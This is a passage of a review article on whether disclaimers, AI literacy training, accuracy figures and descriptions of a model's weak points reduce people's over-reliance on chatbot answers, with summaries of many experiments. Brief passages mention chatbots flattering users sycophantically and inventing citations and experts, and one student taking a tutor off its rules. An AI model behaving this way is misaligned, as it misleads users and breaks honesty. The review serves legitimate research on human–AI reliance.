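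Participants also faced no consequences for accepting a wrong answer about jellyfish in space, whereas a wrong answer about a medicine might harm them. Chen and colleagues think messages about AI might have a larger effect when accuracy is crucial. That is possible, but high stakes might also make everyone check the answers, whether or not they had seen a video.

The experiment tested a single viewing, and nobody knows how long even the small effect on contradictory replies lasts, or how people respond when newspapers describe the models as prediction machines and advertisements describe them as caring companions. Participants answered the questions in the same session, while the explanation was still fresh, so the videos are unlikely to make more difference a month later. Longer courses might do better. The participants were also unusually well educated, with about 95% holding at least a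 four-year degree, so the results may not carry over to people with less schooling.

### Shorter descriptions

Most people will never watch a five-minute video about attention and sampling, and are more likely to read a one-sentence description of a language model in a news story or on a product page. Researchers have tested several such descriptions, mostly by asking people about trust rather than observing what they do.

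Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, randomly showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products written either with or without human-like language. The human-like descriptions did not make people more likely to trust the products overall. The type of product, combined with the particular kind of human-like wording, seemed to matter more. Stone (2025), in the conference poster *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 participants a news story containing either human-like or computational metaphors. The choice of metaphor made no difference to the mental capacities that participants attributed to language models. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots, but not above that of adults.

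Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, gave 280 Italians one of three texts of equal length: a history of AI, a description of its technical characteristics and its performance on language and reasoning tasks, or, as a control, a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then imagined using AI systems in medicine, insurance and personal relationships and rated how much they would trust each one. Neither AI text changed trust compared with the recipe. Willingness to follow the system's recommendations was 4.51 out of 7 after the technical text, 4.25 after the history and 4.30 after the recipe, and none of these differences is statistically significant. Trust clearly differed by domain and was highest for insurance and lowest for relationships. Participants found the technical text the hardest to understand, rating its comprehensibility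 3.22 out of 5, compared with 4.58 for the recipe.

These results are consistent with the machine video not lowering trust, but they are weak evidence about reliance because they are only ratings. Guidi and colleagues' technical text was also largely about what AI can do, which is not what someone would write to make readers cautious.

### Descriptions of motives and competence

Descriptions of an AI system seem to have more effect when they give it a character than when they explain how it works. In MIT Media Lab's *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told some people that a chatbot was caring, others that it was manipulative and others that it had no motives, then had them all talk to the same chatbot. MIT News reports that the chatbot offered mental health support, and that people's beliefs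 beforehand significantly affected how trustworthy, empathetic and effective they found it.

Perhaps the difference is how easily people can apply what they have read. Someone who reads "This chatbot cares about you" knows how to take its next reply, but someone who reads "This chatbot predicts the next word" must first work out what that implies. The kind of use may also matter, because a warm reply to someone in distress is more open to interpretation than a factual answer, such as the depth of the Mariana Trench.

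Describing an AI system's competence can have an unexpected effect. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe and colleagues introduced participants to a travel-booking agent by comparing it to a kind of person. To choose the comparisons, they asked people to rate many of them for warmth and competence, then picked one for each combination.

| | High warmth | Low warmth |
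|---|---|---|
| High competence | "trained professional travel assistant" | "shrewd travel executive" |
| Low competence | "toddler" | "inexperienced teenager" |

Every participant then used an equally capable agent, which a human was secretly operating. People who had read a low-competence metaphor rated the agent more highly afterwards than people who had read a high-competence one. This is probably because an agent that books a hotel properly exceeds the expectations set by a metaphor like "toddler" but only meets those set by "professional".

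"It's just autocomplete" is also a low-competence metaphor. If the same contrast applies to language models, someone who expects a phone keyboard and gets a clear, well-organised answer about tax law may be more impressed than someone who expected an expert. The metaphor would then backfire, but this is only a conjecture. Khadpe and colleagues measured how people rated the agent, not whether they accepted its errors. In 2020 few people had used a chatbot that worked well, whereas most users today have experience that shapes their expectations alongside any label.

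Developers can also make a chatbot seem human through its design, without describing it. Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, ran an online experiment with 2,165 Americans in which a simulated language model replied either in text alone or in text and speech. Adding speech led people to see the system as more human-like and rate its information as more accurate, although a voice is not evidence of accuracy. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), an experiment across several countries, people sent more messages to a chatbot with a human-like design, but the design did not raise trust in every group. An exploratory analysis found higher trust among Brazilian participants, for example.

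### Which beliefs go with taking advice

Companies and teachers often explain how language models work, hoping that people will stop treating them as minds and rely on them less. This assumes that people rely on a model because they see it as a mind. Two studies that measured both beliefs and behaviour suggest that this is partly true, but that only some beliefs about a model's mind affect how much people rely on it.

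In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues also had participants rate ten of the mental capacities. People who rated language models higher on cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often (p = 0.010). Ratings for the capacities the researchers grouped as emotional, including free will and self-awareness, did not predict agreement.

The link between cognitive ratings and agreement is small. One extra point on the seven-point scale goes with a rise in agreement from about 75% to about 78%. In the first experiment, the companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point, from 4.47 to 5.00. Even if these beliefs directly cause reliance, that change would move agreement by less than two percentage points, and an experiment with 150 people in each group would probably miss it. To have a visible effect on behaviour by changing these beliefs, a message would have to change them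 far more than these videos did.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer labelled as ChatGPT's, and let them change their first answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so the researchers controlled its accuracy. It conflicted with that first answer on 39% of the questions, and in those cases participants switched to it 58% of the time.

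The participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states and for consciousness, on scales from 1 to 100. Those who saw more intelligence in it, such as memory, reasoning and planning, took its advice more often. Those who saw more experience in it, such as happiness, fear and guilt, took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and therefore a poor source of facts. They note that the pattern might differ for advice on relationships or mental health.

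People who thought ChatGPT was more likely to be conscious did not take its advice more. The correlation was slightly negative (r = −0.10), and the Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. They did report trusting ChatGPT more in general (r = 0.25), so a study that asked only about trust would have suggested that belief in machine consciousness makes people rely on chatbots more.

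Both studies are correlational on this point. People may think highly of a model's intelligence because its answers have been useful to them, in which case the belief is partly a result of reliance. But if beliefs do drive reliance, the ones to change are beliefs about intelligence. Telling users that a chatbot has no feelings wouldn't address those beliefs and might even remove a reason for caution. Telling them that it isn't intelligent might reduce reliance, but this is hard to do honestly when models reason well on many tasks. An honest explanation would have to distinguish intelligence from reliability, since a system can reason well and still state a false date. The machine video doesn't make this distinction.

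Colombatto and colleagues' results also show that people learn little about a model's reliability from using it when they don't find out whether its answers were right. The advice was correct 62% of the time, about as often as participants were on their own, and it barely changed their accuracy, which was 62.7% before advice and 63.1% after. Participants did not grow warier over time. When the advice conflicted with their own answer, they switched to it 57% of the time in the first 20 questions and 60% in the last 20. People who happened to receive more accurate advice were no more willing to take it.

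Lower trust doesn't necessarily protect people either. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers discredited AI as a source before participants read AI-generated misinformation. Participants trusted AI less in general, but the misinformation influenced their reasoning as much as before. They had learned that the source was unreliable but did not apply this to the claims they read.

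People who understand how language models work seem to trust them less. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, those who knew little about the mechanisms reported higher trust than those who knew more. Guidi and colleagues likewise found that people with greater awareness of AI trusted the imagined systems somewhat less. These findings don't show that explaining the mechanism lowers trust, because people who know a lot about language models differ from other people in many ways. They may have studied a technical subject, used the models for longer or started out more skeptical, and watching a five-minute video doesn't give someone that background. In interviews, the technically expert students backed up their doubts with specific weaknesses of ChatGPT. The novices had first accepted its fluent answers and became more critical as they gained experience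 with it.

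## Do AI training and knowledge of a model's weak points reduce reliance on wrong answers?

The machine video lasted less than five minutes, and a proper course might do more. AI literacy training usually covers how to write prompts and when to check an answer, as well as next-word prediction.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Researchers in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional references, or both. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had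 planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

(The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they don't equal the simple gaps between the columns.)

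These scores average over all six cases. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three flawed cases, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did was probably larger.

The trial can't show whether training helped, because all 44 doctors had taken the course. Untrained doctors given the same flawed advice might have lost 30 points, or the same 14. But flawed advice was still a serious problem after 20 hours of training, even though the doctors were free to ignore it.

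The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect good advice that the second group never received rather than harm from the bad advice. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests how much good advice can help. Its 58 doctors in Pakistan had also had AI training, and those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they probably also rejected or overlooked a fair amount of good advice.

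Some of that 29-point gain may be due to the training. In the trial that Lin cites, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors were not trained to use GPT-4, and access to it gave them no significant gain. But they already scored about 74% without it, which left much less room for improvement. The trials also used different models in different countries. Only a trial that randomly assigned doctors to take the course or not could show whether the training contributed.

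Medical students show a similar pattern after much less teaching. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), Hayden, Blanco and colleagues gave second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 stayed the same. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. Students could apparently tell that the chatbot had influenced their answers, but not whether it had made them more accurate. This study had no untrained group either.

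### Teaching people to use the tool

Some training teaches people to get more out of a model but covers little about its errors. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this kind of training on 758 employees of the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents giving an overview of prompt engineering.

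About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at these tasks. The overview helped a little. On a 10-point scale, graders gave the work an average of 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4, and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the overview.

The other 373 consultants had to tell a company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that seemed complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4, given the instructions and files, would reach the wrong conclusion. A careful reader of the interviews would find details that pointed to a different answer.

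| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

The consultants with the overview did worst, so there is no sign that the training protected them. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be chance (p is between 0.08 and 0.10), but the overview group also finished significantly faster than the group with GPT-4 alone. One plausible explanation is that learning to use the tool well made consultants more willing to hand it the whole problem.

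Graders who didn't know the right answer scored each recommendation for coherence, judging only how clear and persuasive it was. Recommendations written with GPT-4 scored higher even when they were wrong, so a manager reading them would have had less reason to suspect a mistake.

This is a single case that the researchers designed to be too hard for the April 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models are far stronger and might well solve it, but the result still matters for any task that is too hard for the model people are using.

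Training in prompting can also improve the advice itself. Language models tend towards sycophancy, meaning they agree with what the user already believes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked options in survival exercises, first alone and then with an AI assistant. After participants were trained in prompting, either generally or specifically about sycophancy, the assistant repeated their own wrong rankings back to them less often and gave better advice, though errors from the conversation still appeared in it. Typing "I think the answer is B, is that right?" makes the reply less useful as a check, and a short lesson can address this.

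### Lessons about AI and its errors

Other lessons try to make people more critical. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports on a short workshop for middle-school students, who then used a language model on science problems. They were less likely than a control group to accept prompts that left out necessary information, and they asked more follow-up questions when a prompt was likely to produce a poor answer. But their overall ability to tell complete prompts from incomplete ones was not reliably better than the control group's, so some of the improvement may come from judging all prompts more strictly.

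*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes LLMimic, a much longer version of the system explanations in the previous section, in which people play a language model going through training. Afterwards, players rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 against 51.4). Players' trust fell from 5.13 to 4.70, but the control group's fell almost as much, from 4.91 to 4.54, probably because the control material also discussed the limitations of AI. If so, trust fell because people heard about the limitations, and acting out the training added little.

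Three experiments measured reliance more directly, using older kinds of AI system that make predictions rather than chat. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) gave people different tutorials before they made decisions with the help of a machine-learning model. People who were good at the task were less likely to over-rely on the model after an interactive tutorial about the particular model they were about to use. No tutorial changed the reliance of people who were bad at the task, which makes sense because doubting an answer helps only someone who can produce or recognise a better one.

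*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports an experiment with 249 participants in which people who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on the AI. A tutorial showing that the AI's advice could be wrong helped participants judge their own performance more accurately, and those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately. However, the tutorial may have made matters worse for people who had underestimated themselves.

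*To Err Is AI!* (2024) tests a more hands-on approach, in which participants debug an AI system by critically examining its performance. The researchers hoped this would teach people when to rely on the system. Instead, people relied on it less overall, possibly because they saw its weaknesses early on. This general drop in reliance hurts users when the system is accurate.

### Warning people about AI as a source

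In misinformation research, "inoculation" means warning people, before they see a misleading message, how it might mislead them. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested this kind of warning about AI in two experiments with 1,223 American adults. Participants read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich end up benefiting everyone. ChatGPT wrote most of the article, and the researchers edited it. Participants then rated how much they agreed with claims such as that lower taxes on companies and high earners would benefit all of society.

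Some participants first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases from their training data, sometimes state falsehoods and can't tell accurate information from inaccurate. The passage lowered general trust in AI without noticeably changing the article's influence (p = 0.60), which is the effect that Blanchard and colleagues describe. A passage praising AI changed neither trust nor influence.

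The second experiment used a new article and a longer warning, which explained, among other things, that AI tools can invent statistics, quotations and studies and attribute them to experts who may not exist. The article did this, citing, for example, research by a "Professor Michael Roberts" at a conference that never took place. Trust fell again, and this time the article's influence also fell slightly, though not significantly (p = 0.07).

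A 77-word correction after the article did reduce the article's influence (p = 0.008). It reported that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it summarised the criticisms of the theory. The effects of the correction and the warning did not differ significantly (p = 0.41), so the experiment does not show that corrections work and warnings don't. People who read both the warning and the correction were not detectably more favourable to the theory than people who read only a few neutral sentences about economics.

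Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warned participants had become more skeptical but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the article. That fits Chiang and Yin's finding that tutorials helped only people who were already good at the task. A correction gives people the missing knowledge, but a chatbot user reading a new answer doesn't have one, because someone must first find the error.

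An educational activity may make a warning about AI more effective. In *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, 400 people read either a neutral article or a misleading AI-written one about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. A written warning about AI-generated information reduced both trust in AI and the article's effect on beliefs, and adding an educational activity reduced both further. The article still influenced people who got the warning, with or without the activity.

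In all these experiments, participants read an article rather than asking a question of their own. People may be more critical of an article arguing for a policy than of a chatbot's reply to something they want to know. Or they may be less critical, since people who ask a question usually plan to use the answer and so have a reason to check it.

### Why specific knowledge might work better

Knowing that a chatbot often invents citations gives people a reason to treat some of its answers differently from others, while knowing that it predicts words does not, because that applies equally to every answer.

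Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 questions and has time to check 20 of the answers. Twenty of the questions ask for a citation, and the chatbot gets half of those wrong. It also gets 5% of the other 80 wrong, for a total of 14 wrong answers. If the person knows only that the chatbot makes mistakes, they might as well check 20 answers at random, which will catch 2.8 errors on average. If they know it often gets citations wrong, they will check those 20 answers and catch ten errors.

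Users also know what type of question they are asking before the answer arrives. An invented citation may look exactly like a real one, but the user can still see that it is a citation. Blanchard and colleagues use the term category-based skepticism for doubting an answer because of its type. They distinguish it from output-based skepticism, which depends on something odd in the answer itself, such as a contradiction. Because wrong answers are often as fluent as right ones, knowing which categories are prone to errors could help where careful reading doesn't.

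This works only if people check. If the user in the example ignored every citation, they would avoid ten wrong ones but also lose ten right ones.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, ran the best-known test of whether knowing a model's specific weak points helps people. Their 225 participants worked with AI systems to detect fake reviews, classify satellite images and identify birds. Some also read short descriptions of how well the AI performed on particular kinds of case. The descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people notice more of the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate.

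A blanket warning can't produce both of those changes because they go in opposite directions. Descriptions of a model's weak points are among the few measures so far that seem to reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

The evidence is thin, though. Cabrera and colleagues tested systems that sort images and reviews into categories, a much more clear-cut task than helping someone with a tax return. Blanchard and colleagues describe targeted cues as promising but note that none of the studies they reviewed varied the type of content within one experiment. None had tested, for example, whether the same people check medical answers more carefully than restaurant tips after a warning about medicine. The invented 100-question example shows how much people could gain if they used knowledge of a model's weak points perfectly, but no experiment has yet measured how much of that gain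 chatbot users actually get.

### Stated accuracy and expectations

Developers can also tell users how often a system is right. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) had people predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. People followed the model more when told it was more accurate. How well they then saw it perform also affected their trust, and changed how much the stated accuracy influenced them.

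In three experiments, Lu and Yin's *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* found that people with no information about a model's performance judged it by how often it agreed with them on questions they felt sure about. This is reasonable if their confidence is justified. But if they are confidently wrong, it leads them to trust a model that shares their mistakes and reject one that would correct them. It would also lead them to place a lot of trust in a sycophantic chatbot, because it tends to agree with them.

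Users can't tell which answers are wrong from a single accuracy figure, any more than they can from the explanation "it predicts words". But an accuracy figure can lead them to rely on the model either more or less. A user who learns that a model gets 97% of such questions right has a reason to rely on it more, which no disclaimer provides.

People also need to compare the figure with how often they would be right themselves, and *Knowing About Knowing* found that many people misjudge their own accuracy.

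Accuracy figures can affect attitudes too. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) studied an assistant that detected meeting requests in emails and made many mistakes. They tried showing its accuracy, explaining with examples how it worked, and giving users a slider to control how readily it flagged an email. These measures set more realistic expectations and helped keep users satisfied. They also compared two equally accurate versions, one that tended to miss requests and another that tended to raise false alarms, and people judged the two very differently. So a single accuracy figure can hide a difference that matters to users. But the study measured acceptance of the assistant, and users can be satisfied with an assistant without using it carefully.

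### Weak points that are hard to describe or that move

The main objection to teaching people specific weak points is that language models fail in irregular ways. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of what a model can do a "jagged technological frontier" because a model can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person, even within the same piece of work.

In their consulting case, GPT-4 failed because the interview notes changed the meaning of a spreadsheet that looked complete, not because it was weak in a subject like law or arithmetic. A warning that "it may miss a detail in one document that changes how to read another" would be true and specific. But a consultant would have to read both documents carefully to know whether the warning applied, and by then would hardly need it. Descriptions of a model's weak points help most when people can recognise the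 risky cases at a glance, as they can with citations.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people play a game in which they decided whether to accept an AI's recommendations and learned from the results. People worked better with the AI when its errors followed a simple rule and when it failed every time the rule applied, not just sometimes. Language models do poorly on both counts because their errors depend on many things at once and their answers to the same question vary.

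A list of weak points might also make people less careful about everything else. In the 100-question example, the user who checks only the citations misses the four errors in the other answers. This would be a serious problem if people thought the list was complete.

In another 2019 paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make people worse at working with it, because the new version fails in places where they have learned to trust it. Chatbot developers release new models every few months, and users often don't choose when theirs changes.

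The harm from an outdated description depends on what has changed. If the new version of the invented chatbot gets 10% of citations wrong instead of half, and still gets 5% of everything else wrong, checking the 20 citations will catch two errors, compared with 1.2 from checking at random, so the old advice still helps a little. But if the new version gets only 5% of citations wrong and half of 20 questions about medicine doses wrong, checking the citations will catch one error, compared with 2.8 from checking at random.

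An old warning therefore stays useful as long as the answers it covers are still worse than average, even if they have improved a great deal. Once they are no worse than the rest, checking them first wastes effort, and users can't tell from the chat window that this has happened.

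## Do general warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" change behaviour?

A general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." is easy to display and applies to every topic. It stays true as long as ChatGPT makes any mistakes, whereas a list of the model's specific weak points can go out of date. But the warning appears with right and wrong answers alike, so it helps only if it makes people read or check more carefully.

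### The standard warning and medical students

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested that exact wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback under ChatGPT's name supporting the other diagnosis, and could keep or change their choice. The researchers randomly assigned some students to also see the warning, displayed prominently on the screen.

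Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no difference; p = 0.84). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved or doubled the rate of switching.

The students gave ChatGPT's advice little weight, with a weight of advice of 0.15 compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier experiments on advice-taking. (With only two diagnoses to choose from, a student either ignored the advice or adopted it completely, so 0.15 is essentially the share of cases in which they switched.) Kıyak and colleagues think the students found ChatGPT so unconvincing that a warning could hardly make it less so. Alternatively, most of them may have already seen the same warning in ChatGPT itself, so the group without the warning knew what it said. Either way, the result may not apply to people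 who accept most of a chatbot's answers.

The trial also can't show whether the students were right to ignore the advice, or whether less switching would have been an improvement. The researchers wrote each case to include signs of both diagnoses, so neither keeping nor changing the first answer was clearly a mistake.

The one hint that the warning had an effect is that, among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059). Perhaps the warning made some of them think harder without changing their decisions, though the difference could be due to chance.

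### A warning at the end of the answer

The best result for a disclaimer comes from Bo and colleagues, whose 400 participants had more room to improve. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas were in one jar (403) and how many jellybeans were in another (856). They answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for every question and showed each equally often.

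One group saw plain advice, which was an answer followed by a few sentences of reasoning. The disclaimer group saw the same advice with a sentence at the end reminding them to "verify this information" because the model might not know their full context. A third group saw advice in which the words that GPT-4o had given a low token probability were coloured red or pink. The last group saw an implicit answer, meaning an argument that pointed to one option without naming it or, for the jars, a calculation without its final step.

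The table gives the share of helpful advice that people followed (RLR), the share of harmful advice that they declined (RSR) and the appropriate reliance ratio. For the jars, people counted as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighted words | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: RLR | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Logic: RSR | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
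| Logic: ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Jars: RLR | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Jars: RSR | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Jars: ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |

On the logic questions, highlighting and implicit answers led people to reject significantly more of the harmful advice. People also seemed to follow less of the helpful advice, though those drops could be chance. Only the disclaimer significantly raised the ratio (p = 0.04). With it, people used slightly more of the helpful advice and less of the harmful advice.

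This result is surprising because the disclaimer was identical on every answer. It could only have worked by making people think again about what they had read, yet the disclaimer group spent about as long on the advice as the plain group did. Chance is a serious alternative explanation. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with the plain group's 12 times, once for each measure on the logic questions and at three thresholds for the jars. Following their registered plan, they did not correct for the number of tests. If none of the measures worked and the 12 tests were independent, there would still be about a 46% chance of at least one result below p = 0.05. The jar tests overlap, so the real figure is lower, but one result at p = 0.04 is still weak evidence.

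For the jars, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio of helpful to harmful advice that people followed. If only near-total adoption counts as following advice, the ratio was 1.91 in the disclaimer group, the highest in the study, compared with 1.45 for plain advice (p = 0.2). The disclaimer group followed less of both kinds of advice (39% instead of 47% of the helpful advice, and 21% instead of 32% of the harmful advice), which looks like people becoming more hesitant about all of it.

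The implicit answer did worst on the jars, where people followed good and bad advice about equally often. Bo and colleagues suggest that many people didn't think the missing sum was worth doing. People who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and said it gave them less confidence.

None of the three measures detectably changed how many answers people got right. On the logic questions, participants scored 36.0% alone and 46.1% after advice. They could have reached 62.1% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the model's. Their confidence also tended to grow more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the model than after a right one (p = 0.02). The disclaimer group was the only one in which people who followed bad advice gained less confidence than people who followed good advice.

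The experiment was also a slightly unfair test of the disclaimer's advice to verify the information, because people could only reread the question and the argument.

### A warning from a tutor that was often wrong

*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, tested a similar warning in a real course. In March and April 2024, 199 database students at a Canadian university did an assignment for bonus marks with help from a GPT-4 tutor. They answered the first question alone, ticking every option they thought correct, and could then revise their answer with the tutor. For some students, chosen at random, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to double-check them.

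The tutor was bad at this question, which the researchers hadn't intended. After using it, students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw disclaimers lost 0.05 marks and the others lost 0.14 (p = 0.06). The disclaimer group also changed slightly fewer of their ticks (1.04 against 1.26, p = 0.19) and wrote longer messages to the tutor (an average of 26 words against 22, p = 0.03), perhaps because they took more care to explain their problem.

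Based on this evidence, the researchers recommend disclaimers as an easy way to reduce over-reliance. The difference in marks narrowly misses statistical significance, but it is in the expected direction and comes from students doing work that counted towards their grades. The larger weakness is that the tutor's advice was mostly poor, so anything that made students ignore it would have protected their marks.

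### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

The same classroom experiment tested a different kind of message. Before using the tutor, some students read its whole system prompt, the written instructions that developers usually give a chatbot before a conversation starts. Others read a short summary of the tutor's goals and restrictions, which said, for example, that it would offer hints and learning strategies but no code or direct solutions. The rest read an unrelated text about education. Everyone had to stay on the page for at least 20 seconds.

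Reading about the tutor made students expect more of it. Their ratings of how helpful it would be rose by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.03 points for students who read the unrelated text. After students used the tutor, ratings fell by 1.28 points in the group that had read about it and by 0.83 points in the other group (p = 0.05). Over the whole experiment, ratings fell by 0.92 points in the first group and 0.80 in the second, so the early boost disappeared and perhaps led to some extra disappointment.

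"The tutor can help you learn by giving hints" describes what the developers wanted the tutor to do, but a student may well read it as a description of what the tutor does well. Neither version included information on how often the tutor was right.

Neither version changed students' marks or how many ticks they altered, either. Reading the full system prompt had two effects that the researchers can't fully explain. Students gained less confidence in their answers than the control group, which was appropriate given how poor the advice was, and they more often put the question in their own words instead of pasting it in. The prompt also led at least one student to try to break its rules, and this student reported taking the tutor off topic and making it write code.

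In their comments, students asked for other information, such as accuracy statistics, a confidence percentage for each answer and references to the course material. Some wanted their instructor to guarantee the tutor's answers, so that they wouldn't be responsible for any mistakes.

### Longer and sterner warnings

People can easily miss a footer, so they may need a warning they can't skip. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, an experiment with 500 American adults who viewed sample chats about health. One group saw only the usual footer, "AI can make mistakes". The others first worked through a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example conversation. They had to wait five seconds at each card, rate its importance and say whether they already knew about the risk.

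The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (p < 0.001). Cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. Some people also saw cards on how language models work, for example that they generate text by probability, but these had no significant extra effect on trust (p = 0.071). This fits the other evidence that explaining how the models work does little to make people warier.

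Zhou and colleagues had hoped that the cards would also make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. Confidence was slightly lower with the cards (3.85) than with the footer (3.97), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with more knowledge of AI reported more confidence after the cards, while people who don't enjoy effortful thinking reported less. Every group saw the footer or something stronger, so the experiment can't show whether the footer itself has any effect. It also measured only attitudes, not reliance.

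*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) measured behaviour, but with an image classifier, not a chatbot. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. An AI suggested an answer for each of the first 60 samples, and its mistakes were all of the same kind. Participants then judged 25 samples without the AI.

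In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The emphasis on errors made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, and less likely to keep making the AI's mistakes once they worked without it. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced this later copying. But in the third, people who had read the warning and worked with the AI still made more errors than people who had no AI.

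People could do Vicente and Matute's task well without the AI, because anyone who looks carefully can see which colour dominates. A warned participant who looked again could therefore overrule the AI with good reason.

Even telling people directly to be careful doesn't reliably help. In the four experiments of *Interacting with fallible AI*, researchers told some participants to remain skeptical and check each piece of advice from an AI that made errors. They measured how well people could distinguish two categories, a score that doesn't rise just because someone becomes warier of everything. The instruction improved this score in one experiment, but in the other three it made no difference or seemed to make people slightly worse.

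Warnings may work better when they ask for a specific action. Bickmore et al. (2021) studied voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and found that people who heard a disclaimer with medical advice were much more likely to say they would contact a health professional before acting on it. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found that disclaimers had mixed effects on this kind of intention when 115 people rated 15 invented chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. This evidence is weak because the replies with and without disclaimers also differed in other ways. Both studies recorded only what people said they would do, and people may say they would call a doctor but not call one.

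### Why the results differ

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed this literature and concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. A few differences between the experiments could explain much of the variation in results.

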